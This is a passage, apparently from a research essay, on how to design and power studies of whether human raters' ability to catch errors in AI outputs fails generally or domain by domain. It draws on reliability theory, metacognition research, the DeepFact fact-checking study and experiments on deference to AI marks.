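| All fields | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

These figures are correlations, so 0.50 doesn't mean that business judges were right half the time. At first sight, the table supports the domain-by-domain hypothesis. Across the four named fields, knowledge ranges from 0.38 to 0.73, while consistency and predictability barely vary. Knowledge therefore seems to explain why psychology is so far behind.

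The tasks are a more likely explanation. Knowledge in psychology was 0.65 among students but 0.17 among experts, and three of the experts' four tasks were to predict whether psychiatric patients or prison inmates would be violent. The students mostly judged other things, such as intelligence or how well two people got on. Accuracy also varied more within fields than between them. In business, it ranged from 0.12 for security analysts predicting returns to 0.98 for students forecasting sales. In medicine, three pathologists' severity ratings of 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived.

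Even the order of the fields is doubtful. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error and for their estimate of how many studies with weak results had probably gone unpublished, the business figure fell from 0.55 to 0.22, slightly below psychology's 0.24 on the same scale. They caution that this correction works poorly when studies differ as much as these do. But if it is even roughly right, the gap between the best and worst fields mostly disappears.

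The meta-analysis doesn't show at what difficulty judges in each field start to fail, because the studies had no common scale of difficulty. It also can't show how raters' performance correlates across tasks, because only 68 of the participants took part in more than one. None of the tasks involved judging AI output.

The lens model could be more useful in a new study of evaluators. The cues would be features of an AI output that a rater can see, such as broken references, contradictions or unexplained steps, and the outcome would be the number of errors in the output. Predictability would measure how well those features predict the number of errors. If newer models remove the visible signs faster than the errors, predictability will fall. A fall from 0.7 to 0.35 would cut the accuracy of the judge in the example from 0.45 to 0.22, even with her knowledge and consistency unchanged. Since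 a few AI models write for many fields, accuracy could fall in law, medicine and software at about the same time.

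## How many raters and items are needed, and how noise hides a correlation

A rater who is right 75% of the time in the long run could easily score 60% or 90% on ten medical outputs. This random variation hides correlations between domains, because a rater who gets lucky in medicine is no more likely to get lucky in law. A study with too few judgements per rater can therefore find no correlation even when raters' true accuracy is strongly correlated across domains.

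### From one item to forty

Reliability is the share of the variance in raters' scores that comes from real differences between them. Suppose raters' long-run accuracies in a domain average 75%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A single judgement is either right or wrong, so its variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Real differences between raters account for about 0.01 (0.10²) of that 0.19, so a single item has a reliability of about 0.05.

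Luck averages out over more items. If one item has a reliability of $\rho_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a score on $K$ similar items:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

Ten items have a reliability of 0.5/1.45, or 0.34, and 40 items have 2/2.95, or 0.68. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI models, uses this formula to explain why a benchmark with a hundred questions can rank models consistently even though a single answer has a reliability of only about 0.09.

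Charles Spearman's attenuation formula of 1904 then shows how much of a correlation survives. If scores in two domains have reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

When the reliabilities are equal, the observed correlation is just the true one multiplied by the reliability. A true rater correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.04 with one item per domain and as 0.54 with 40. The number of raters who give a study an 80% chance of detecting it is about

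$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}(r_{\text{observed}})}\right)^2 + 3$$

Artanh rescales correlations so that their sampling error is about the same at every value. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the usual 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation. To find how many raters are needed to distinguish a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4, researchers replace the denominator with the difference between the artanh values of the two observed correlations.

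| Items per domain | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.8 | Raters to detect it | Raters to tell 0.8 from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 100 | 380 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 25 | 75 |

Detecting a correlation only requires showing that it isn't zero, which takes fewer raters than distinguishing a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4. With 40 items, those two correlations should be measured as about 0.54 and 0.27, so the gap between them is half the gap between 0.54 and zero. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of raters needed, although the increase is a little smaller here because the correlations are compared on the artanh scale.

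Estimating the correlation precisely takes many more raters. If 25 raters judge 40 items per domain and their scores correlate at 0.54, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.28 to 1.14. This interval excludes zero but leaves most positive values possible. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 420 raters. All these figures apply to each group of specialists separately and assume that researchers know the reliability exactly.

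Researchers can trade raters for items up to a point. With two domains, 100 raters judging ten items per domain make 2,000 judgements, as do 25 raters judging 40 items per domain. But at 20 minutes per item, as in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, judging 40 items in each of eight domains would take each rater more than 100 hours. Each rater could instead judge four of the eight domains, with the combinations rotated across raters, so that about a fifth of the raters judge both domains in any given pair.

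Recchia and colleagues' first experiment asked one question per domain, so it needed thousands of participants to detect a correlation between domains, but it had 192. Their second experiment may also be too small, because its 106 participants mostly followed GPT-4 and so differed little in accuracy. If the true standard deviation of their accuracy was 4 points, the 12 questions in each domain had a reliability of about 0.09, and a true correlation of 0.8 between raters' accuracy in two domains would appear as 0.07. Detecting that would take nearly 1,500 people, so a reanalysis that found no correlation would be very weak evidence that none exists.

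### Correcting for noise

Researchers can in principle undo the attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$, but they have only estimates of the reliabilities. When those estimates are small and uncertain, the corrected correlation can be far from the true one. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated studies of tasks like the Stroop task with realistic amounts of noise. When the true correlation was 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared two ways of scoring an AI model's training images and got impossible corrected values in 70 of 100 classes of image. Researchers should therefore report the uncertainty of a corrected correlation, and Moss (2019),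 in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, provides a method and software for calculating it.

The crossed random-effects model corrects for luck as part of the fit, and it can't produce a correlation above 1. But its estimates are still imprecise when the data contain too little information. Rouder and colleagues tested a hierarchical model, which works in much the same way, on simulated studies with 200 people and 100 trials per condition. When the true correlation was 0.2, the estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. Rouder and colleagues think the model's main advantage is that its estimates come with a measure of uncertainty, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time.

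They also point out that adding people reduces the random error in a correlation, while adding trials reduces how far the raw correlation falls short of the true one. A study with thousands of raters and a few items each would therefore produce a very precise estimate that is too low.

Evaluation scores should be less noisy than Stroop scores, because a Stroop score is the difference between two averages and combines the noise of both. However, the drop in a rater's accuracy as outputs get harder is also a difference, so it has the same problem. Suppose raters judge 20 short and 20 long outputs in each domain, and their true drops in accuracy correlate at 0.8 between law and medicine. If the true drops have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters, detecting the correlation takes about 100 raters, compared with 25 for overall accuracy. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it takes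 nearly 900. This is discouraging because these drops are better evidence of general limits than overall accuracy is.

### When small studies made an ability look specific

Research on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own accuracy, has already had this problem. People with good metacognition are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. For years, psychologists disagreed about whether people with good metacognition in one kind of task also have it in others. A few studies found a correlation, but most did not and concluded that metacognition is specific to each kind of task.

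Those studies had between 23 and 52 participants, and most were brain-imaging studies with other aims. If the observed correlation is typically 0.2, a study of 52 people has about a 29% chance of detecting it, and a study of 23 people has about a 15% chance. Such studies would therefore probably produce null results whether or not the ability is general.

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 young adults on four tasks of 40 questions each. Participants remembered word pairs, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and did a working memory task with letters and numbers. Every question had two options, and participants rated their confidence after each answer. The researchers calculated metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers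 from their wrong ones, relative to how well they do the task.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation between individual scores | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and working memory | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| General knowledge and dots | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| General knowledge and working memory | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Dots and working memory | 0.25 | 0.65 |

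Scoring each person separately gave only two statistically reliable correlations out of six. Under the hierarchical model, five of the six intervals excluded zero, and the sixth, for word pairs and dots, ran from −0.03 to 0.60. In the researchers' own simulations, the hierarchical model was more accurate with 40 trials per task, and the methods were equally accurate with 400.

The study is good evidence that the earlier null results were uninformative, but weaker evidence about how general metacognition is. The hierarchical estimates are on average about three times as large as the raw correlations, so most of their size comes from the model's correction for noise. Mazancieux and colleagues also switched to the hierarchical model after collecting the data, having preregistered a different analysis.

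The hierarchical model's highest estimate was 0.69, for a visual task paired with a knowledge task. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (Benwell, Mohr and colleagues, 2022) tested another such pair in a larger sample. Its 473 participants compared numbers of dots and the populations of countries, with about 140 trials per task. Individual scores for metacognitive efficiency correlated at only 0.09 between the tasks, compared with 0.21 in the smaller study, even though having over three times as many trials should have raised the correlation. Unless knowing country populations differs from other general knowledge in some important way, 0.69 is probably too high.

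### Response style can be more general than skill

Benwell and colleagues also measured d-prime, in this case how well people could tell which box had more dots or which country had more people. This is closer to what evaluators do, and it correlated at 0.26 between the tasks. People's general tendency to report high or low confidence correlated at 0.52.

Noise could explain some of this gap, because a less noisy measure will show a higher correlation. The researchers warn about this in their metacognition scores. But noise probably doesn't explain the gap for d-prime. With this many trials, luck should account for only about a fifth of the variance in d-prime, so correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.26 to about 0.33.

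The confidence correlation may have little to do with how sure people feel. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) found signs that people who favour high or low numbers on questionnaires do the same when they rate their confidence. But a preference for the left or right option correlated at only 0.06 between the dots and country tasks.

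If evaluators are similar, their readiness to accept AI outputs may carry over from reviewing contracts to reviewing prescriptions more than their ability to spot errors does. This is another reason to calculate rater correlations separately for the criterion and d-prime.

### Raters who are too similar, too accurate or not trying

Studies can also get the rater correlation wrong because of who takes part. Suppose general skill accounts for 80% of the variance in raters' abilities, so the true correlation is 0.8. If a company's screening removes three-quarters of the variance in general skill, the true correlation among the remaining raters is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5. Their abilities also vary less overall, so the reliability of 40 items falls from 0.68 to about 0.45, and the observed correlation falls from 0.54 to 0.22. Detecting it would take about 150 raters instead of 25. Correcting for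 unreliability would only bring the estimate back to 0.5, because the correction doesn't account for the screening.

Items that are too easy have a similar effect. If the same unscreened raters judged outputs on which they averaged 98% instead of 75%, 40 items would have a reliability of about 0.17, and detecting the correlation would take about 400 raters. Items so hard that everyone guesses are worse, because all the differences in scores are luck. The correlation could therefore seem to disappear on the hardest outputs even if the same people were struggling in every domain. Researchers need to check that accuracy is above chance before they interpret such a drop.

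Careless raters usually raise the correlation. Suppose attentive raters average 75% in both law and medicine, and their abilities in the two domains are unrelated. If one rater in ten clicks at random and scores about 50% in both, scores on 40 items per domain will correlate at about 0.30, or 0.40 after correction for luck. The careless raters also raise the reliability from 0.68 to 0.75, which would make the study look better.

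*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of false correlation in two online samples totalling 779 people. Most people report few psychiatric symptoms, so random answers on a symptom survey look like severe symptoms. People who answered randomly also did the tasks carelessly, which made the symptoms appear related to performance. Larger samples made false positives more likely, because they make spurious correlations easier to detect, just as they do real ones.

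Carelessness can weaken correlations too. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, surveyed 1,112 Turkish students, of whom 11% ignored an instruction to choose a particular answer. Removing those students made the correlations with related questionnaires slightly larger. For evaluators, whether carelessness raises or lowers a correlation depends on how difficult the outputs are to judge. If attentive raters score about 50%, the same as random clickers, the clickers only add noise.

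Dropping everyone with a low score is a poor remedy, because it also removes people who tried and failed. Zorowitz and colleagues found that excluding people who were careless on the surveys eliminated the false correlations, while excluding people based on task performance alone worked less well. Evaluators could get similar checks, such as an output that tells them which button to press. The checks should be spread through each session, since people's attention comes and goes. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* reports that rates of disengaged answers in large educational tests reach 28% and vary by both question and person.

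Attention is one of the general limits the study is about, so if researchers exclude everyone whose attention ever lapses, they remove some of the differences they set out to measure. It would be better to exclude only people who fail several attention checks, and to report the results with and without them.

A bad day can also create a correlation if a rater judges both the legal and the medical outputs that day. *Measured or Real?* describes this problem in AI models, where measurements from the same training run share errors that no reliability correction can remove. It solves the problem by taking the two measurements from different runs. With people, researchers could correlate a rater's legal score from one day with her medical score from another, as long as every rater judges both domains on both days.

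### High reliability does not mean high accuracy

A reliable score ranks raters consistently, even if they are all bad. If researchers reversed the answer key, so that every correct judgement counted as wrong, 75% accuracy would become 25%, but the reliability and the rater correlation would stay the same.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easily people could misread such figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu knew the right verdict on every point. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the AI's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the answer key. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same as the AI, so 0.52 was not a measure of the AI's quality.

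In simulations with the AI's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the science answers differed in quality. Clustering in the AI's errors also raised the coefficient, which would have been about 0.47 if the errors had been independent and occurred at the same rates.

These results concern one AI judge, and the coefficient describes how consistently the checklists rank the science answers. In a study of evaluators, it would describe how consistently the items rank the raters, so these particular numbers wouldn't apply. But reliability would still depend on how much the raters differ, shared errors could still raise it, and only an answer key could show whether anyone is right. A study with many human raters would mostly avoid one of Zhu's difficulties, which is that a single AI judge with a single prompt provides no way to measure differences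 between judges.

### Simulating the study before running it

The formulas above deal with one problem at a time, while a real study will have careless raters, easy items and tired sessions all at once. Researchers can find out whether their design would still work by inventing data in which they know the truth:

1. Turn each hypothesis into numbers. Under the broad-wave hypothesis, failure thresholds might have a standard deviation of half a doubling in expert checking time, and under the domain-by-domain hypothesis, two doublings. The broad wave needs at least two versions, one in which raters differ in the shared limit and one in which they are all alike, because the second produces almost no rater correlation.
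2. Generate judgements from each version with the planned numbers of domains, raters and items. Include a realistic share of careless raters and some variation between sessions. A small pilot study can supply plausible values.
3. Fit the planned model to several hundred invented datasets from each version, and record the estimates and intervals.
4. Change the design until the versions rarely produce the same estimates. More raters will help with rater correlation, but the estimate of threshold synchrony depends mainly on the number of domains.

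For rater correlation, the formulas already give rough ranges for the estimates. With 100 raters, 40 items per domain and a known reliability, a true correlation of 0.8 should produce corrected estimates between 0.57 and 0.98 in 95% of studies, and a true correlation of 0.2 should produce estimates between −0.09 and 0.48. With 25 raters, the ranges widen to 0.28 to 1.14 and −0.40 to 0.74, so an estimate of 0.5 would be consistent with a true correlation of either 0.8 or 0.2.

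Researchers should then publicly register, before collecting data, which results will count for each hypothesis. For example, a confidence interval for the threshold spread that lies entirely below one doubling could count as support for the broad-wave hypothesis, and one entirely above it as support for the domain-by-domain hypothesis. An interval that includes one doubling would leave the question open. A low rater correlation should not count against a broad wave.

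The registration should also cover the rules for excluding raters and a fallback model in case the first fails to converge, as happened in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Mazancieux and colleagues ran their simulations after they had the data. If they had run them beforehand, they could have registered the hierarchical model, and their correlations would be more convincing.

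## Experiments that tell a general limit from a knowledge gap

Raters who can all follow at most 20 reasoning steps have no measurable rater correlation, because they are all alike. Researchers could still reveal their limit with an experiment that cuts a 24-step argument to 16 steps and leaves its error in place. Every rater would go from misjudging the argument to judging it correctly. The reliability paradox arises because a correlation depends on differences between people, while an experiment depends on differences between conditions, which can be large even if everyone responds in the same way.

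Researchers have to assign how long people spend on each judgement, because the time people choose to take reveals little about whether more time helps. A slow rater may be thorough or confused. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether content was true. Judgements that took more than 34 seconds were right 74.1% of the time, and faster ones 67.3%. The extra time may have helped, or the slower judgements may have come from more careful people. In *Bias in the Loop*, accuracy barely correlated with time spent (less than 0.04), yet in a regression that sorted participants into four groups by time, slower participants were more accurate.

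### Varying resources and knowledge together

Researchers could give some evaluators one afternoon to check the memo, the prescription and the proof, and give others three days. Half of each group would also get a page of notes stating the legal, medical and mathematical facts needed to spot the three errors. This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors, here time and notes.

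Suppose evaluators with one afternoon and no notes catch 30% of the errors. If three days raise this to 70% and the notes raise it only to 35%, the main problem is lack of time. If the two results are swapped, the main problem is lack of knowledge.

A study of many domains could vary four general conditions:

- Time. One group gets the time that evaluators have at work, and others get half or double. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied both the time available and when people could use a language model. Its task required little background knowledge, and it recommends varying knowledge next.
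- Length. The same planted error appears in a two-page and a 40-page version, and the added pages are correct and relevant.
- A second task. Raters keep a string of digits in mind while they read, which uses up working memory but doesn't change what they know about the subject.
- Fluency. Researchers rewrite the same content in more polished or persuasive prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), adding explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

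Three other factors change what raters know:

- A reference sheet states the facts and rules that an output depends on. Other raters should get an equally long sheet of true but irrelevant facts, because any sheet takes time to read and may make people more careful.
- A short course teaches part of the subject beforehand.
- Specialist status can't be assigned, but lawyers, doctors and programmers can all judge outputs from every field.

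A reference sheet can also save raters the work of searching, so it partly tests the effect of having more time. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers against a PDF with people who also had automated help finding supporting information, and found no reliable difference in average accuracy. The help mostly reduced searching, so the result doesn't show what would happen if people received facts they could not otherwise find.

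Seven factors with two levels each make 128 combinations, far too many to run in every domain. It would be more practical to test every combination of time and reference sheet in every domain, and test the other factors in smaller experiments. Each output should also appear in every condition, so that an easy output doesn't make one condition look helpful. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly rotates planted errors across participants.

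Detecting an interaction takes many more raters than detecting a simple effect. Suppose raters average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, as before, and each judges 40 outputs in a domain under one combination of time and reference sheet. About 45 raters give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of time. Detecting a ten-point change in this effect from adding the sheet takes about 180 raters, and a five-point change takes about 720. If each rater instead judges ten outputs under each of the four combinations, about 56 raters can detect the ten-point change, provided the conditions affect everyone about equally. The outputs with and without the sheet would then have to cover different topics, because raters could remember what they had read.

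### What each hypothesis predicts

| Change | If a general limit binds first in every domain | If knowledge gaps bind first |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Accuracy rises by a similar amount in every domain | Little change, unless raters use the time to look things up |
| Longer output, same error | Accuracy falls at a similar length in every domain | Little change |
| Second task | Accuracy falls by a similar amount in every domain | Little change, because raters lack the facts however well they concentrate |
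| More fluent text | Everyone accepts more errors, including specialists in their own field | Mainly people outside their own field accept more errors |
| Reference sheet | Little change, or a fall if reading it uses up time | Accuracy rises in the domain the sheet covers |
| Short course | Little change | Accuracy rises in the domain taught |
| Specialist instead of non-specialist | Small advantage, which shrinks as outputs get longer | Large advantage, which remains on long outputs |

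Finding that extra time helps evaluators is not enough to support the broad-wave hypothesis. If extra time helps a great deal in law but not at all in medicine, a general limit is the first constraint on evaluators only in law. Researchers therefore have to compare the size of each effect across domains, as well as the failure thresholds.

These experiments should also use outputs of medium difficulty. Raters who are already guessing can't get much worse when they also have to remember digits, and raters who already catch every error can't benefit from a reference sheet. In both cases, seeing little change wouldn't help distinguish a general limit from a knowledge gap.

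A more basic objection is that any limit will appear if researchers push evaluators hard enough. With ten seconds per document, evaluators would fail in every domain, but this would not show what stops them at work. The conditions therefore have to resemble real ones, and the two kinds of help should take about the same time. Researchers could compare an extra hour of reading with an hour's lesson in the subject. Both would probably help somewhat. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming competitions, said they could not reliably judge AI output in areas they did not understand, and that under time pressure they accepted larger pieces of work with less scrutiny.

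### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

If knowledge gaps were the whole problem, specialists working on their own subjects should do well. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* with PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each of whom had published as a first author in their field. The students wrote research questions about their own specialities, AI systems answered with long reports, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

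The students judged a sample of important or risky claims from each report. Of the 621 claims, 143 were hidden tests. In 120 of these, the researchers had planted an error in a sentence from a report. One error swapped the findings of two papers, and another changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. The other 23 test claims were correct.

Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. AI agents then checked the same claims over three more rounds. When an agent's verdict differed from the current one, the agent supplied evidence, and the student decided whether to change the verdict. The agents in the last two rounds used DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checking system that the researchers built.

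| Round | What the students did | Claims needing their work | Share of their time | Test claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judged alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 2 | Audited SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 3 | Audited DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 4 | Audited DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Several details suggest that something other than a lack of knowledge held the students back in the first round. The researchers could plant these errors with little expertise in the fields, and anyone who opens the two papers can see that a sentence has swapped them. The students also usually recognised a good argument when they saw one. In the second round, the student was wrong and the agent right on 40 test claims, and she accepted the correction on 32 of them. On another 23, she was right and the agent wrong, and she kept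 her verdict on 19. About a month after the last round, the researchers revealed how they had made the test claims, and the students agreed with 142 of the 143 official verdicts.

An earlier pilot suggests the same thing. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims, then got worse as the session went on. But small gaps in knowledge also mattered. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less reliable on a report about retrieval, another topic within language model research. Huang and colleagues give no figures for either observation.

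### How much of the DeepFact result is a general limit

Fifteen reports at three per student imply only five students, one for each field. If the true accuracy of such students has a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% confidence interval around 60.8% runs from roughly 44% to 78%. No student judged reports from another field, so a weak student and a difficult field would look the same. The researchers resampled the reports and got an interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points for the last round's gain, but this treats the 15 reports as independent when each group of three had the same judge.

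The students' score of 60.8% also looks worse than it is because most of the test claims were unsupported. The researchers planned about four unsupported claims for every supported one, and the final set had slightly more than five. If any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching a planted error, as in the researchers' tests of AI checkers, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 120 out of 143, or 83.9%. The students scored lower because they accepted too many unsupported claims. If they correctly accepted 21 of the 23 supported claims, for example, they caught 66 of the 120 errors, or 55%, and would have scored about 73% on an even mix of supported and unsupported claims.

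Growing suspicion could also explain some of the improvement, since rejecting more claims raises the score on this mix. It can't explain all of it, because rejecting every claim would score only 83.9%. The students finished at 90.9%, which requires judging at least ten of the 23 sound claims correctly.

Time pressure is a plausible cause of the poor start. The project took a little over 400 expert-hours, including work by the researchers' own annotators. If all 400 hours had gone to these 621 claims, the first round would have taken about 25 minutes per claim. The researchers say that a difficult claim can take hours. The students earned about $30 an hour on average and had to pass the hidden test for full payment, so they had some reason to be careful. But the experiment didn't vary the time spent per claim, so it can't show how much better the students would have done with several hours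 for each.

Much of the students' accuracy clearly came from the AI's evidence. In the second round the agent alone was right on about 73% of the test claims, so the students' 80.4% was only about eight points better than they would have done by copying it. Accuracy also rose when AI agents took over the auditing, and a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one. The researchers conclude that the available evidence matters more than the auditor's skill.

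That evidence could have fixed either kind of failure, because an agent that finds the right paper saves the student an hour of searching and may also tell her something she did not know. The study also does not show how much a second look would have helped without the agent. No verdicts improved in that round on the 16 test claims that both the student and the agent got wrong, but students may never have looked at these again, since they mostly returned to claims on which the agent disagreed with them.

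A repeat of the study could distinguish between the explanations by assigning specialists to four groups. One would get no help, the second several more hours, the third a list of relevant papers without any verdict, and the fourth the agent's full argument. If the extra time helped as much as the full argument, lack of time would explain most of the original failures. If only the papers or the argument helped, specialists either lacked knowledge or could not find the evidence even with more time. DeepFact is fairly good evidence that specialist knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate checking, but it doesn't show which limit the students reached first.

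### Two experiments to repeat in other domains

DeepFact had no control group. Two much larger experiments assigned their conditions at random, though each covered only one kind of task.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out from a checklist stating which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

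When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points (interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap with the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

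The size of these gaps matters more here than the effect of the label. On average, teachers left between 46% and 64% of a three-point error uncorrected, even though they could read the fair mark off a checklist, so neither missing knowledge nor limited memory explains this well. Some teachers may have disagreed with the benchmark, since several commented that they consider illness or family circumstances when grading. But many probably deferred to the mark they had been given, and such deference could affect evaluators in any field.

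A tendency that all evaluators share may not affect them equally. The AI label widened the gap by 0.53 points among humanities teachers and had no reliable effect among science and mathematics teachers. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about differences between groups. If this difference is real, a shared tendency could still produce failures at different times in different subjects. Researchers could test this by attaching the same two labels to flawed legal memos, prescriptions and programs.

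The team is also developing a training programme for teachers on overseeing AI, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Researchers could usefully compare a general course like this with a short course in law or pharmacology. If the general course improved evaluation in every domain without teaching any subject matter, deference to AI would be a likely cause of the original errors.

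In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas tables. The experiment crossed three factors. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Some workers had to correct any figure they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

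None of the three changed accuracy much. Workers who had to type corrections flagged less, but they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a model that included workers' backgrounds. The bonus had no reliable effect, which suggests that low effort was not the main problem. This is a weak test, though, because the bonus was small and only one worker in ten would get it.

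The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of errors in which the AI got a digit wrong and about 77% of those in which it took a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure. Only 21% recognised that one figure was correct, which required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

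This looks like a knowledge gap, but the general rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so workers either did not consult them or could not apply them. There were also only ten tables, so one confusing table could account for much of the difference between error types. A follow-up could move the relevant rule next to the figure for some workers and give others a lesson on emissions accounting. The workers had overlooked the rule if moving it was enough, and had not understood it if only the lesson helped.

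### Comparing specialists with themselves

Lawyers may check contracts better than other people because they are better evaluators in general, since law schools select careful readers. Comparing each lawyer's evaluations in law with her own evaluations in other subjects controls for this.

In the invented d-prime values given earlier, lawyers scored 2.4 on legal outputs and 1.0 on medical ones, while doctors scored 1.2 and 2.2. Lawyers therefore did 1.4 better in law than in medicine, and doctors did 1.0 worse:

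$$\frac{(2.4 - 1.0) - (1.2 - 2.2)}{2} = 1.2$$

This is the same specialist advantage as before, but general ability can't inflate it. If lawyers had more general ability and scored 0.3 higher on everything, their difference would still be 1.4, so the answer would not change.

Chess researchers have compared the same players inside and outside their specialties. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) tested expert players who specialised in different openings, the first moves of a game. On positions from their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* estimates that a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master outside her own openings. That is a large drop, but a master is still a very strong player, so much of her skill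 would carry over.

This comparison can't rule out that people choose fields that suit them or try harder on familiar work. A randomly assigned short course avoids both problems, though it teaches much less than a law degree. Using both methods would be more convincing than using either alone.

### When knowledge saves memory

How much people remember also depends on what they know. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then had them rebuild it from memory. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

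They proposed that the master has the same short-term memory limit as everyone else but sees familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where the beginner sees separate pieces. Someone who can hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember more than 20 pieces.

The result on random boards overstated the effect of scrambling, partly because the study had only three players. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory even for random material. They point out that a few small familiar groups still occur by chance. Scrambling therefore removes most, but not all, of an expert's advantage.

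Suppose an evaluator can hold five chunks in memory. A contract lawyer who groups four steps of a legal argument into each chunk can follow 20 steps, while a beginner with one step per chunk can follow five. The beginner fails first, and both the knowledge gap and the memory limit contribute, because more knowledge or more memory would have helped. An evaluator could also fail at different points in different domains despite the shared limit, if training in some domains produces larger chunks than in others.

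Researchers could try an equivalent of the random board by writing contracts under an invented legal system and giving every rater its rules. Lawyers should lose much of their advantage on these contracts. If lawyers and doctors then start to fail at about the same contract length, but lawyers can evaluate much longer real contracts, the difference between the lawyers' limits on real and invented contracts estimates how much legal knowledge extends the shared limit.

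Lack of knowledge can also change how people respond to a heavy load. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that people without expertise rely too much on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex. *Managing Verification Debt* notes that the time needed to check AI work depends on the checker's expertise. A 20-minute limit may therefore be comfortable for a specialist but severe for a beginner. A study should include several time limits so researchers can compare the two groups under similar pressure.

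### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether time pressure hurts specialists more than beginners can depend on how researchers measure the harm. Suppose it lowers specialists' accuracy from 95% to 85% and beginners' from 70% to 60%. Both groups lose ten percentage points, so there is no interaction. In log-odds, though, the losses are very different:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.21 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.44$$

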